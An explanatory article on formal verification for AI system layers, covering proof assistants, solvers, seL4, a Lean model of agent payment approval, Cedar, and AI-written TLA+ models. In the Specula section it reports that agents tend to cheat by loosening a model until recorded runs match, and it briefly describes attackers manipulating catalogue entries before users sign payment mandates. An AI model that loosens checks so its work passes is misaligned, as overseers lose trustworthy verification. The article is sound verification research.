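# Formal proofs and executable specifications for checking claims about the layers of AI systems

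## What is being checked, and with what tools?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that hardware or software does what a precise description requires. A computer program checks the proof, so confidence in the result does not depend on a person carefully checking every step. Engineers first applied the method to small, critical systems such as processors, compilers and operating system kernels, and now also apply it to parts of AI systems.

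An AI system in everyday use is a stack of parts, or layers, each with its own inputs and outputs. People make claims about all of them:

| Layer | What it does | An example claim |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | Carries out arithmetic and moves data | The multiplier returns the correctly rounded product of any two numbers. |
| GPU kernel | Performs one numerical operation on a graphics processor (GPU) | This GPU kernel multiplies matrices. |
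| Training and conversion software | Adjusts the network's numbers, often on many processors, and later rewrites the network for faster use | Training on a thousand processors gives the same network as training on one. |
| Trained network | Turns an input into scores or an answer | No barely visible change to this photograph changes its label. |
| Serving software | Groups users' requests and runs the network on them | A user's answer does not depend on who else is using the server. |
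| Agent software | Lets the network's output trigger actions in the world | The agent never pays without approval. |

None of these sentences is precise enough to prove, and most verification work starts with this kind of gap. "Multiplies matrices" doesn't specify the output when a result is too large to store, and "without approval" doesn't specify whether approving a $10 payment also approves a $12 one.

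### From a test to a proof

A test of a function that sorts numbers runs it on one list and compares the result with the expected one. For example, given 3, 1, 2, the function should return 1, 2, 3. A thousand such tests cover only a thousand of the infinitely many possible lists.

A specification is a precise statement, in a formal language, of what the function must do on every input. For sorting, the output must be in order, meaning that no element is larger than the one after it, and it must have the same elements as the input. The introductory tour of Rocq, a widely used proof tool, specifies sorting with these two conditions. Without the second, a one-line proof would show that a program that ignores its input and always returns the empty list satisfies the specification, since an empty list has no two elements in the wrong order. The second condition must also count repetitions, or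 else a program could return 1, 2 when given 2, 2, 1.

Freer and Subramanian's (2026) lecture *Lean*, about the proof tool of that name, accidentally illustrates the same problem. It defines a type of sorted lists and then builds a value of that type under a comment that describes the list 1, 3, 5. By the lecture's own definition, the value contains only 1 and 3, and the 5 is a lower bound attached to the empty tail. Lean still accepts the value because it does not check it against the comment.

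An executable specification is one that can be run. For example, a slow but obviously correct sorting function can be the specification for a fast one. Engineers run both on the same lists and compare the outputs.

A proof needs a mathematical object to be about. That object is the formal model, a mathematical description of the code, the hardware or the environment. A model of the sorting function might say that sorting an empty list gives an empty list, and that sorting any other list means setting the first element aside, sorting the rest, and inserting that element just before the first one that is at least as large, or at the end if there is none. As Tolmach and Klaus (2026) write in *The proof is in the spec*, "The model is not the code". This model leaves out that the real program may store its numbers in 32 bits and may run out of memory.

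Given a model and a specification, a proof can cover every list at once. The empty list is already in order. Suppose the function correctly sorts every list of some length, and take a list with one more element. The function sorts all but the first element, correctly by assumption, and then inserts the first. Every element before the insertion point is smaller than the inserted one and every element after it is at least as large, so the result is in order, and no element has been added or lost. The claim therefore holds for lists of every length. The proof is machine-checked once a computer program has verified every step, including those a mathematician would accept as obvious.

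### Numbers that round

Arithmetic adds a difficulty that affects nearly every layer. Computers hold most of the numbers in a neural network in floating-point form, with a fixed count of significant digits and an exponent. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* illustrates the effect with a format of three decimal digits, in which 1230 + 23.4 comes to 1250, because the exact answer of 1253.4 does not fit. The common 64-bit format keeps about sixteen digits, which is still too few for this pair of sums:

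(10^20 − 10^20) + 1 = 1

10^20 + (−10^20 + 1) = 0

In the second sum, the bracket should equal −99,999,999,999,999,999,999. The nearest number the format can hold is −10^20, so the 1 disappears before the final addition. The hardware rounded each result correctly, but the school rule that grouping does not affect a sum no longer holds. Thinking Machines added eight numbers, whose true total is zero, in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, all tiny.

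A GPU kernel for matrix multiplication adds up long rows of products in whatever order suits the hardware, so anyone who wants to verify it must choose what "multiplies matrices" means. It can mean that the output matches, to the last bit, the output of a reference program that adds in a stated order. A looser meaning is that the output lies within a stated distance of the exact product. A theorem can also treat all numbers as exact, which makes the proof much easier but leaves out rounding.

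### How the tools reach a verdict

In a proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq, people (or other programs) write definitions, theorems and proofs in one formal language. A proof is itself an object in that language, and it must match its theorem as a value must match its type. For example, the theorem that 3 is odd means that there is a whole number k with 3 = 2k + 1. A proof consists of such a k and evidence for the equation. Lean accepts the proof if k = 1 and, as de Moura (2026) shows in *Lean*, immediately rejects it if k = 2.

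Nobody writes long proofs out in this form. Users give commands called tactics, such as "split into cases" or "argue by induction", which build the proof object piece by piece. As Rocq's *Core language* describes, a small program inside the assistant, the proof checker, then verifies the finished object. (Specialists call it the kernel, but it is unrelated to GPU kernels.) Freer and Subramanian put the size of Lean's standard checker at about 8,000 lines. The checker examines only the finished object, so it doesn't matter how erratic the search for the proof was. This is a large part of the appeal of proof assistants for work with language models. Proof checkers have had bugs too, and Lean now comes with four additional checkers for rechecking proofs, according to de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*.

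An automated solver such as Z3 takes a formula with unknowns and searches, without step-by-step guidance, for values that make the formula true. To prove a claim, the user submits its negation. According to teaching slides from the University of Rochester, the claim always holds if no values satisfy the negation, and any values that do satisfy it are a counterexample. For example, if the claim is that x + 1 is always greater than x, the solver finds no exception for whole numbers. It does find one for signed 32-bit machine integers that wrap around, x = 2,147,483,647, where adding 1 produces a large negative number. The solver may also return "unknown", and according to a course at the University of Waterloo, a run can take a long time.

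Program verifiers apply such solvers to the text of a real program. Verus does this for Rust, a language common in systems software. Next to each function, the programmer writes what must be true of the inputs and what will then be true of the output, and Verus translates the code and annotations into formulas for Z3. Because the number of rounds in a loop is usually not known in advance, the programmer also supplies an invariant, a property that is true before the first round and stays true after each one. A sorting loop's invariant could be "the first i elements are in order, and the list still has its original elements". Z3 then checks that the invariant holds before the first round, that a single round preserves it, and that it implies the specification when i reaches the end of the list. If Z3 cannot prove all three, the programmer adds hints or a stronger invariant.

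Model checkers suit systems in which the order of events matters. The language TLA+ describes such a system as a set of starting states and a set of permitted steps, and its standard checker explores every state that those steps can reach. A model of the paying agent might have three kinds of step: the agent edits the amount, the user approves it, and the agent pays. The invariant is that the agent only pays an amount the user approved. An exhaustive search soon finds the run in which the agent drafts a payment of $10, the user approves it, and the agent changes the amount to $500 and then pays. OCamlPro's *Unrolling and BMC* calls such a sequence a trace, and engineers value it because it shows exactly how the failure happens. The method is limited by how quickly the number of states grows. Ten components with ten states each can combine in ten billion ways, so users check small cases, perhaps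 two agents and three payments, and hope that a larger system has no new kind of error.

### The trusted base

All these verdicts depend on things the tools did not check. The trusted base of a proof is everything that the proof does not establish but that must be correct for it to hold for the real system. For a sorting function proved correct in Lean, the trusted base includes the proof checker, the compiler that turns the function into machine code, and the processor that runs it. If a proof relies on Z3, the trusted base also includes Z3, which is a far larger program than a proof checker.

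Engineers can partly choose what goes into the trusted base. SampCert, a library that generates random noise to protect people's data, has a correctness proof of more than 12,000 lines and runs in an Amazon product. Its developers wrote their own tool to extract the running code from the Lean definitions. According to Lean (2026), the trusted base therefore includes that tool but not the Lean compiler. Whether this is an improvement depends on which of the two is simpler and better tested.

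Whichever tools are chosen, the statement they check may not be the one intended. According to Lean's reference manual, Lean can establish that someone has proved a statement, "but not whether it is the intended statement".

### seL4, a proof about a real program

The best-known proof of this kind is about seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that has full control of the hardware and keeps other programs apart. In their paper *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to prove that the kernel's C code meets its specification. The kernel then had about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code.

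The specification describes what each operation does and leaves the method open. For example, when the microkernel decides which program runs next, the specification permits any program that is ready. A second, executable specification, which the team generated from a Haskell prototype, narrows this to a fixed order of priorities with queues, and the C code implements the queues with pointers. The main theorem is that the C code refines the top specification, meaning that the specification allows everything the code can do. To prove it, the team defined when a state of the code corresponds to a state of the specification, then showed that every step of the code has a matching step in the specification, after which the two states still correspond. The model lets user programs behave in any way, so the theorem covers malicious ones too. The microkernel therefore never crashes or enters an infinite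 loop, provided that the assumptions hold.

Designing and writing seL4 took 2.2 person-years. The proof is 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years, of which 11 went into work specific to seL4 and the rest into reusable tools and libraries. Most of the work in the first stage of the proof went into proving more than 150 invariants. Later changes also took considerable work. One new feature, which made up less than 5 percent of the code, required about a person-year of new proof because it broke properties that the rest of the proof relied on.

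Testing and student projects had found 16 defects in the C code, and the proof uncovered another 144, mostly typing errors, misreadings of the specification, and code that the programmers had not fully updated after the specification changed. In one place the code compared a value with zero, although the hardware signals "no interrupt" with the value 255. Klein and colleagues grant the cynic's objection that such a proof only shows that the code has the same bugs as the specification, but reply that the specification is a third of the size of the code when both are written in the same notation, and much easier to think about. That reply seems right for a microkernel, but it is weaker for any layer whose purpose is harder to write down.

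The trusted base was considerable. According to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, the proof covered 7,500 of the 8,700 lines of C and left out the code that starts the system. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what must still be trusted today, including the start-up code, the assembly code, the hardware and the management of its caches (fast temporary memory). On some processors, the compiler no longer has to be trusted because automatic tools compare the compiled program with the C code.

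Those assumptions can fail in practice. In July 2026 seL4 (2026) disclosed a crash in all earlier versions for certain 32-bit Arm processors, including verified configurations. A program with enough permissions could request cache maintenance on a page of memory no longer in use, and the resulting fault crashed the whole system. The theorem was still true because it assumed that cache maintenance works. In the code the proof covers, seL4 reports no departure from the specification in more than fifteen years.

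The proofs have since grown to over a million lines. In August, Proofcraft (2026), a company that extends them, completed a proof that seL4 on 64-bit Arm prevents programs from learning one another's data without permission, though the proof does not cover leaks through timing. The verified microkernel still runs on a single processor core (Heiser, 2026, *seL4*), while the machines that train and serve large networks have many. Heiser adds that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so a specification ten times as long would need about a hundred times the work.

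That estimate comes from proofs that people wrote mostly by hand. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues reported in *AlphaProof Code* (November 2026) that AI agents had written about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof about the software behind the Signal messenger. The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description, roughly three times as many lines as seL4's C code.

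## How does a sentence about an AI system become a theorem or a test?

The claim "the agent never makes a payment without a person's approval" might apply to a simple system in which the agent requests payments, a person approves some of the requests, and one or more worker programs send the approved payments to a bank. Each request has a number that stands for a fixed payee and amount, so request 7 might be $100 to a certain hotel. To change the amount, the agent must make a new request and get a new approval. This already rules out a run in which a person approves $10 and the agent then pays $500.

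The formal model needs a state and a set of permitted steps. The state can be three lists of request numbers: *given* for the approvals a person has given, *used* for the approvals already used, and *paid* for the payments made. All three start empty. When the person approves request 7, the model adds 7 to *given*, and when a worker pays it, the model adds 7 to *paid*.

### Two attempts at the rule

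A natural first version of the rule is that every payment has a matching approval. In the model, this means that every number in *paid* is also in *given*. Suppose the person approves request 7 once and a worker pays it twice. The hotel has received $200 and *paid* contains 7 twice, but the rule still holds because 7 is in *given*.

The rule therefore needs a second part requiring that no two payments use the same approval, which in the model means that no number occurs twice in *paid*. To enforce it, the payment step now requires that 7 is in *given* and not in *used*, and it adds 7 to both *used* and *paid*. *paid* is a list because a mathematical set ignores repetition. If it were a set, it would not record the second payment, and the rule could not exclude it.

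Google's Agent Payments Protocol, released in 2025, had the same gap. In it, a user authorises a purchase by signing a "mandate". *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) points out that mandates had signatures and expiry dates, but the protocol did not require anyone to check whether a mandate had already been used. A retry before the expiry date could therefore repeat the payment. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) reports that version 0.2, released in April 2026, added defences against such replays.

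### Two workers and one approval

So far, a worker checks the approval and pays in a single step. Real software usually takes longer: a worker looks up the approval in a database, calls the bank, and then marks the approval as used. To describe this, the model needs a "check" step, in which a worker sees that 7 is approved and unused and remembers it, and a separate "pay" step. With two workers, A and B, the following can happen:

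1. The person approves request 7.
2. Worker A checks request 7 and finds the approval unused.
3. Worker B checks request 7 and finds the approval unused.
4. Worker A pays $100 and marks the approval as used.
5. Worker B pays $100.

Both workers followed their instructions, and the hotel has $200 again. A test with one worker can never produce this run, and a test with two produces it only if both workers check before either pays, within a window that may last milliseconds.

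Whoever writes the model decides what counts as one step, and a poor choice can yield a theorem that is true of the model but not of the system people run. In *TrustBound*, Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) report a related problem in a payment service for AI agents that they modelled in Lean and wrote in Python. In their model, reading a payment's status from the payment provider changes nothing. When they ran several workers at once, one worker read that a payment was unfinished, then paused. Another worker recorded the final outcome, and the first then applied its outdated status. This left a contradiction in the service's records that prevented it from ever closing its books. The team fixed the problem by locking the database from the read through the update, so that the two happen as a single step.

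The same kind of repair works for the hotel payment. A "claim" step replaces the check. In one indivisible operation, a worker confirms that the approval is unused and marks it as used. When worker B tries to claim request 7 after worker A, the system refuses. The drawback is that if worker A crashes after claiming and before paying, the approval is used up but the hotel has not been paid. Nandi and colleagues accept that drawback. Their service likewise records a claim before it sends a payment, so a retry cannot send the payment twice, and an abandoned claim remains recorded as unresolved.

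### The invariant and its proof

The repaired model fits in a few lines of Lean-like notation. A fourth list, `ready`, holds requests that a worker has claimed but not yet paid.

```
structure State where
  given : List Nat    -- a person has approved these
  used  : List Nat    -- a worker has claimed these
  ready : List Nat    -- claimed, payment still to come
  paid  : List Nat    -- payments made

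inductive Action
  | approve (i : Nat) | claim (i : Nat) | pay (i : Nat)

def step (s : State) : Action → Option State
  | .approve i => if i ∈ s.given then none
      else some { s with given := i :: s.given }
  | .claim i => if i ∈ s.given ∧ i ∉ s.used
      then some { s with used := i :: s.used, ready := i :: s.ready }
      else none
  | .pay i => if i ∈ s.ready
      then some { s with ready := s.ready.erase i, paid := i :: s.paid }
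      else none
```

The function `step` takes a state and an attempted action and returns the new state, or `none` if the system refuses the action. The notation `i :: s.given` is the old list with `i` added at the front. The agent does not appear in the model. Like the user programs in the seL4 proof, it may attempt anything, so a theorem about the model also covers a malicious agent.

The rule is easy to write down, but it is not enough for the proof:

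```
def Rule (s : State) : Prop :=
  (∀ i ∈ s.paid, i ∈ s.given) ∧ s.paid.Nodup
```

`Nodup` means that the list has no duplicates. A proof by induction over steps shows that a property is true at the start and that no step can destroy it. `Rule` fails the second test. Imagine a state in which 7 is in `given`, once in `ready` and once in `paid`. `Rule` is true there, but one more `pay` step puts a second 7 into `paid`. No run ever reaches this state, but an argument that assumes only `Rule` has no way to exclude it. The proof needs a stronger invariant:

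```
def Inv (s : State) : Prop :=
  (∀ i ∈ s.used, i ∈ s.given) ∧
  (∀ i ∈ s.ready ++ s.paid, i ∈ s.used) ∧
  (s.ready ++ s.paid).Nodup

theorem start : Inv ⟨[], [], [], []⟩
theorem keep  : Inv s → step s a = some t → Inv t
theorem safe  : Inv s → Rule s
```

In words, every used approval was given, every request in `ready` or `paid` has a used approval, and no number occurs twice in those two lists taken together. When all the lists are empty, this is trivially true. For `keep`, there are three kinds of step to consider:

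- An `approve` step only makes `given` longer, which cannot break any part of the invariant.
- A `claim` of 7 succeeds only if 7 is in `given` and not in `used`. Since everything in `ready` and `paid` is also in `used`, 7 is in neither list, and adding it to `ready` creates no duplicate.
- A `pay` step moves one 7 from `ready` to `paid`, so the two lists together contain exactly what they did before.

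The invariant therefore holds after any number of steps, and `Rule` follows from it. With the old "check" step, the proof would fail, because worker B can put a second 7 into `ready` while `used` is still empty. Finding a strong enough invariant is often the hard part of such a proof.

Nandi and colleagues use the same kind of induction for a harder question. In their example, a hotel agent requests a $200 payment, no reply arrives, and the business pauses the agent. The payment may still be waiting at the provider and go through minutes later. Their invariant is that every payment, and every remaining right to make one, has an entry in a journal. From it they prove that once the service has stopped admitting payments and no earlier right remains, no further payment can be added. To determine which payments did happen, they must also assume that the provider reports truthfully.

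### Safety and liveness

A system that never pays anyone also satisfies `Rule`, because `Rule` is a safety property, which requires only that something bad never happens. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for example that every approved request is eventually paid. The distinction goes back to *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977), and *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) made it exact. A run that breaks a safety property does so at a definite moment, such as the second payment to the hotel, and nothing that happens later can repair it. An unfinished run can always still satisfy a liveness property. Even if the hotel has waited a year for its money, the payment could arrive tomorrow, so no finite test or log can prove a violation.

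Liveness proofs need an extra assumption, usually that a step which stays possible will eventually happen. Otherwise a worker could postpone a payment forever. *HoldSpec* (Sharma, 2026) includes both safety and liveness properties in a TLA+ model of card holds, the sums a hotel reserves at check-in and charges later. "The customer eventually gets the unused money back" is a liveness property, and "the customer gets it back before the deadline" is a safety property. A customer presumably cares more about the deadline, and a log can show that a provider missed it.

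Gopinath (2026), in *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem*, argues that a specification should include required behaviour as well as permitted behaviour, because limits alone allow a system to refuse every useful task. For the hotel payment, a modest requirement is that at least one run ends with 7 in `paid`. The steps `approve 7`, `claim 7` and `pay 7` satisfy this. The check is quick and, unlike the safety proof, would reveal a typing error in `step` that blocked every claim. It doesn't guarantee that any particular hotel gets paid.

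### One text, four uses

Because `step` is a function that a computer can run, the same text can serve for more than a proof.

| Use | What happens | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem | Lean checks the proofs of `start`, `keep` and `safe`. | Every run of the model, with any number of requests and workers |
| Exhaustive search | A program tries every possible action from every state it reaches. | Every run of the model with a few requests, perhaps five |
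| Random tests | A program sends random actions to the real service and compares the replies with `step`. | The real code, on the sequences tried |
| Monitor | A program replays the live service's log through `step`. | The real code, on the runs that users happen to cause |

The search is useful alongside the theorem because it needs no invariant and produces a trace when something is wrong. Each request is either unapproved, approved, claimed or paid, so five requests give only 4^5 = 1,024 states, ignoring the order of the lists. Sharma's model checker covered 4,096 states in 4.4 seconds. On an early draft of the specification, it found a four-step run in which a hold ended but the clock kept running and the customer's money never came due for release.

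Random tests are easy to produce but tend to miss errors that occur only in a particular state. Sharma planted 61 defects in simulated payment providers and compared several ways of choosing test calls. Random calls found 56 percent of the defects, and ten times as many random calls found 67 percent. A short hand-written set of tests found 69 percent. Tests that worked systematically through the model's states found all 61. As Sharma admits, this result was almost guaranteed, because a defect counted only if some sequence within the model's limits could expose it. The small gain from extra random calls is the more useful result, although Sharma had no access to real providers on which to try the tests.

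Monitoring needs little more than a log. Amazon's PObserve, a tool for its modelling language P, sorts a service's log entries by time and checks them against a formal specification, both in testing and in production. Nandi and colleagues replayed six recorded histories of their service, 64 steps in all, through their Lean model. Lean accepted all six and rejected two faulty histories the team had constructed, one of which included an unauthorised payment. A monitor that reads logs can detect a double payment only after the money has gone, but it can identify the exact entry.

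These uses often require more than one version of the text, and the versions can drift apart. Sharma keeps one in TLA+ and one in Python, and a program checks that both produce the same states. *Veil*, a Lean tool for verifying distributed systems, starts from a single model and includes a proof that its model checker and its automated solver work on the same system. Brooker and Desai, in *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, report that Amazon uses the same specifications for model checking, simulation, proof, monitoring and determining expected test results, so the effort of writing them serves several purposes.

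### What stays outside the formal statement

The model doesn't require a person to perform `approve`. If the agent can press the button itself, the theorem still holds but doesn't protect the user. A real person may also approve $100 for the hotel without noticing that it is in the wrong city. Aviv and colleagues built a test system for the Agent Payments Protocol and showed that attackers can exploit this weakness by manipulating the catalogue entries and messages that shape a mandate before the user signs it. The protocol's signatures protect the mandate only once it is signed, so an attacker can obtain a validly signed mandate for something the user did not intend.

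Lean cannot check whether a statement is the intended one, so people have to judge that themselves. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes software that AI agents wrote and proved under Hickey's direction. To make the statements easier to judge, Hickey has the agents restate each theorem in simpler terms, often as a familiar test, and Lean checks that the restatement follows from the original. For the hotel payment, the restatement could be "no run ends with two payments for request 7". People who cannot read `Inv` can still judge whether that is what they wanted.

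The model also assumes that money leaves the account only through a `pay` step. A payment made by an employee with the bank password, or by a forgotten script with its own access, would break that assumption. Nandi and colleagues added such a payment to their model and showed that it leaves the journal unchanged, so no check of the journal can reveal it. They also simulated two runs in which the service got identical results when it read the payments it knew about, although the provider had taken 200 cents in one run and 300 in the other.

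## How is an executable specification compared with the real code?

The theorem about hotel payments concerns `step`, a Lean function of about a dozen lines. The service that moves the money is a different program, perhaps thousands of lines of Python or Rust. Suppose the service resends a payment whenever the bank takes more than thirty seconds to answer. It could then pay the hotel twice, and the proof would still hold because `step` doesn't model time or retries.

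Engineers have three main ways to find such a difference. They can use a tool to translate the real code into Lean, so that the theorem is about the translation. They can write a test program that runs `step` and the service on the same generated inputs and compares the results. They can also record what the service does and check whether the model allows it. If the tool can translate the code that retries, the proof would fail and expose the retry. Tests and recordings would expose it only if one of them included a slow bank.

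### Translating the code

The tool Aeneas translates Rust functions into Lean functions. For example, a Rust function that adds 1 to a stored 32-bit number becomes a Lean function that takes the old number and returns the new one, or an error if it does not fit in 32 bits. People or AI agents then prove in Lean that the translated function meets a specification. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) applies this approach to cryptographic code. Son Ho, who works on Microsoft's cryptographic library SymCrypt, says in slides from Lean that the team is verifying code faster than it can write it.

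A language model can also translate code into Lean, but Tolmach and Klaus prefer a tool with fixed rules for each construct of the programming language. The tool's developers can prove the rules correct one by one and extend the result to whole programs, as the developers of the C compiler CompCert did. Fixing a faulty rule also corrects every translation that used it, whereas a language model's translations must be corrected one function at a time.

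The trusted base still includes the translator, unless someone has proved it correct, and the translator cannot handle some code. A Google team is working on this problem for "unsafe" Rust, in which the compiler suspends some of its memory checks. Such code accounts for about two thirds of the vulnerabilities in Rust software, according to Lean. The team's developers write Lean specifications in comments next to the code, and Aeneas connects the two. When the tools cannot analyze an operation, the developers state what it requires and guarantees as an axiom. If the axiom is wrong, Lean will still accept proofs that rely on it.

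A translation also reproduces the program's bugs, so it cannot serve as the specification. Someone still has to write down separately what the code should do.

### How Amazon develops Cedar

Cedar is Amazon's language for rules about who may do what in an application. In a to-do list application, one rule might permit users to do anything with their own lists, and another might forbid interns from creating lists. The application sends each request to Cedar, which allows or denies it. The user can also be an AI agent, which a later section covers. A bug in Cedar could let one customer see another's data.

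Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*, explain why they did not write the product in Lean or verify the Rust code directly. Few programmers know Lean, it lacks many libraries, and a failure in production might have forced someone to debug C code that Lean had generated. The tools for verifying Rust could not yet handle much of its standard library, and their models would have been harder to read. The team therefore wrote the core of Cedar twice, in Lean and in Rust. The Lean model, written to be readable, has 1,673 lines. The Rust code has 15,693, partly because it includes optimizations, helpful error messages and a parser, which has no Lean model.

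In the Lean model, the central decision takes only a few lines. Cedar collects the "permit" rules and the "forbid" rules that apply to a request, and allows the request if there is at least one of the former and none of the latter. The team proved seven properties of the model:

- A request is denied if any "forbid" rule applies.
- It is denied if no "permit" rule applies.
- If Cedar allows it, some "permit" rule applied.
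- The order of the rules and any duplicates make no difference.
- Looking up only the relevant rules gives the same decision as looking up all of them.
- Rules that pass Cedar's validator never cause a type error, such as asking whether one user is "less than" another.
- Every function in the model terminates.

The validator took most of the work, 4,686 of the 5,714 lines of proof.

None of these proofs covers the Rust code. To check that it behaves like the Lean model, a program generates a set of rules, some data and a request, gives them to both, and compares the answers. This is called differential testing, and how well it works depends heavily on the inputs. If the program generates rules and data independently, most rules refer to users or attributes that do not exist, and the tests mainly exercise the error handling. Cedar's main generator therefore first creates a schema, which lists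 the kinds of things in an application and their attributes, then data that fit the schema, and then rules and requests about those data. Even so, 35.5 percent of the conditions in a typical run were just "true" or "false". A new generator cut that to 9.7 percent. Amazon runs each kind of test for six hours a day, which usually produces millions of inputs. The Lean model is fast enough for this, taking a median of 6 microseconds per decision, compared with 10 for the Rust code.

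Disselkoen and colleagues published these counts:

| How the team found the bugs | Bugs | Where they were |
|---|---|---|
| Attempting the Lean proofs | 4 | Validator |
| Comparing Lean and Rust on random inputs | 10 | 6 in evaluating rules and requests, 4 in the validator |
| Testing properties of the Rust code alone | 11 | 8 in the parser and formatter, 3 in the validator |

Tests of the Rust code alone covered the parts without a Lean model. For example, they checked whether parsing a printed rule gives back the original rule.

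One of the four bugs found during the proofs made the validator run forever on certain inputs. The team noticed it while writing the termination proof that Lean requires for every recursive function. Random tests had missed it because such inputs are extremely rare.

When the two versions disagree, a person has to decide which one is wrong. Sometimes the model was wrong, as when it rejected "::", a valid internet address. The Rust code used an outside package that accepted addresses with numbers in base 8, and the team eventually replaced the package. The two versions also measured the length of a text differently, because length can mean the number of bytes, character codes or visible characters. The team decided that this ambiguity would confuse users too, and removed the feature.

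The paper also lists nine bugs that the random tests missed. Three needed inputs that the generators never or rarely produced, three needed malformed inputs, and three were in functions that no test called. One of them was in the Rust code for `in`, a basic operator that tests whether a user belongs to a group. Differential testing also cannot find a mistake that both versions share. The proofs can catch such a mistake, but only if it violates one of the seven properties.

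### Checking recorded runs

Cedar should always give the same answer for the same rules, data and request, so comparing the specification's answers with the code's is enough. In a system of several servers, the result can depend on which message arrives first, so two correct runs can end differently. Engineers can instead use trace checking, also called trace validation. They add logging to the code, run it, and have a model checker look for a sequence of steps allowed by the specification that matches the log.

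Replaying the payment service's log through `step` is a simple case of it. Like a test, it covers only the runs that actually happened.

Trace checking has another, easily overlooked gap. It shows that the model allows what the code did, but the model may also allow things the code can never do. In the extreme case, a useless model that lets any worker pay anything at any time would pass every trace check.

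### Claude and the Claude Agent SDK

In September 2026 Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, reported an experiment with the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents. Cherny had Claude Opus 5.5 formalize code from the toolkit in Lean and sometimes in TLA+. A couple of short prompts led to 16 code changes that fixed bugs and race conditions, which are errors that depend on timing, like the double payment by two workers. *The internet discovers TLA+. Now what?* (Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the post about the experiment drew about a million views. Some readers concluded that verification now took only one prompt, and others that nobody knew what such proofs were about.

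Tolmach and Klaus call the bugs real and the result good news, but point out that a run like this does not show that the code is correct. An engineer can confirm a bug in the code itself, even if the model that led to it is poor. The claim that no other bugs remain is only as credible as the model, which is Claude's reading of the code. If Claude left out an error path, or assumed that a function is never called again before it has finished, the proofs would succeed and the bug would remain.

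Wayne (2026) points out in *What TLA+ can and can't check* that TLA+ cannot express every property people care about.

Other developers have since packaged the method for several coding agents. Pi's *agent-formal-verify* tells the agent to test each property against deliberate mistakes, because a property that no mistake can violate is useless as a check. The agent must also trace each counterexample to lines of source code and try to reproduce it. For some Rust functions, the agent runs a checker called Kani directly on the production code, without a separate model.

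### How faithful are models written by AI?

*SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for this comparison. An AI receives the source code of one of eleven real systems, which range from 175 to 5,360 lines, and must write a TLA+ model of that system. The task specifies how much detail to include. For a spinlock, which makes a program retry until a lock is free, the model must cover locking, unlocking and waiting but omit details such as debugging output.

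The benchmark has four scores. The syntax score measures whether the text is valid TLA+, and the runtime score measures how much of the model the checker can execute without errors. For the conformance score, the researchers run the real system with logging and measure the share of the code's actions that pass trace checking. The last score is the share of required properties that hold in the model, such as that no two threads ever hold the lock at the same time. Another language model matches the names in the generated TLA+ model to those in the logs and properties.

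In May 2026 the team published new results through SIGOPS, a professional group for operating systems research. Most language models scored close to 100 percent on syntax, but even the latest leading ones averaged about 46 percent on conformance and 41 percent on the required properties. On the properties, the weakest model scored 16 percent and Gemini 3.1 scored 81 percent.

The team became suspicious of specifications that looked correct after asking Claude for one of Etcd's implementation. Etcd is a database that keeps copies of its data on several servers and uses an algorithm called Raft to keep them in agreement. Claude's specification passed the syntax check and ran without trouble, but it was the one from the appendix of the Raft paper, with very little specific to Etcd. If Etcd had departed from the paper and introduced a bug, a proof about this specification could not have revealed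 it.

Claude Sonnet's model of ZooKeeper, a service that coordinates other servers, had subtler errors. When ZooKeeper's servers elect a leader, each one stores only the latest vote from each of the others. The model instead added every vote to a set, so if server 2 voted for itself and then for server 3, the model kept both votes. Because the election depends on counting votes, the model could reach states that ZooKeeper never enters. The model was also too strict because it ignored any message from a later election round. A real server updates its own round number and then processes the message, which happens in every election.

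To locate such errors, the team splits each recording into single steps, each made up of an action and the states before and after it. The checker tests each step separately to find which action is wrong. In one run, it had no steps to test for a lock operation because no recording had used that operation. The method also loses information when a model simplifies the state. For example, a model that keeps only the length of a log and the label of its last entry cannot represent a check of an entry in the middle.

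A review with the same title, *SysMoBench* (2026), objects that five of the seven distributed systems in the benchmark are variations on one problem, getting servers to agree. The scores may therefore be a poor guide to performance on other kinds of software. They also come from language models that got little help, and agents that can run the code, read the logs and repair their formal models do better.

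### Specula

Specula is such an agent system, from the team behind SysMoBench. According to *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026), an early version won the TLA+ Foundation's 2025 competition for uses of generative AI. *Specula* (Cheng, Pial and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version, which needs no human help between receiving the code and reporting bugs.

The agents first collect invariants from the code, its comments, its history and its users' bug reports, and they must cite evidence for each. This guards against copying textbook invariants that the code doesn't follow. In standard Raft, for example, an entry counts as committed only once most servers have written it to permanent storage. MongoDB, a database with a similar design, can be configured to report an entry as committed once most servers hold it in memory. Specula found this in the revision history and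 wrote a weaker invariant that fits MongoDB's behavior.

The agents then write a TLA+ model that covers whatever could affect the invariants, add logging to the real code, and check the recorded runs against the model. If a run does not match, they repair the model or the logging. Agents tend to cheat at this step by loosening the model, which is the easiest way to make a run match. In a model of Kudu, another database, an agent let a server always overwrite the end of its log with whatever a message contained. All the recorded runs then passed, but a model checker found that a delayed message could now erase an entry the servers had already committed, which violated an invariant. In the correct repair, the server overwrites entries only when they conflict with the message.

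Specula therefore always uses both checks. Trace checking rejects a model too strict to allow what the code did, and model checking rejects one loose enough to break an invariant. A model can still be too loose in a way that breaks no invariant, or that no recording contradicts.

When the model checker finds a violation in a model that has passed these checks, the agents try to reproduce it in the real system. They may send ordinary requests and insert pauses to control the timing, but they may not put the system directly into an illegal state. Of the violations that reached this last stage, 47.5 percent were real bugs, and the agents traced another 48.8 percent to mistakes in the model or the invariants, even though the models had already matched the recorded runs.

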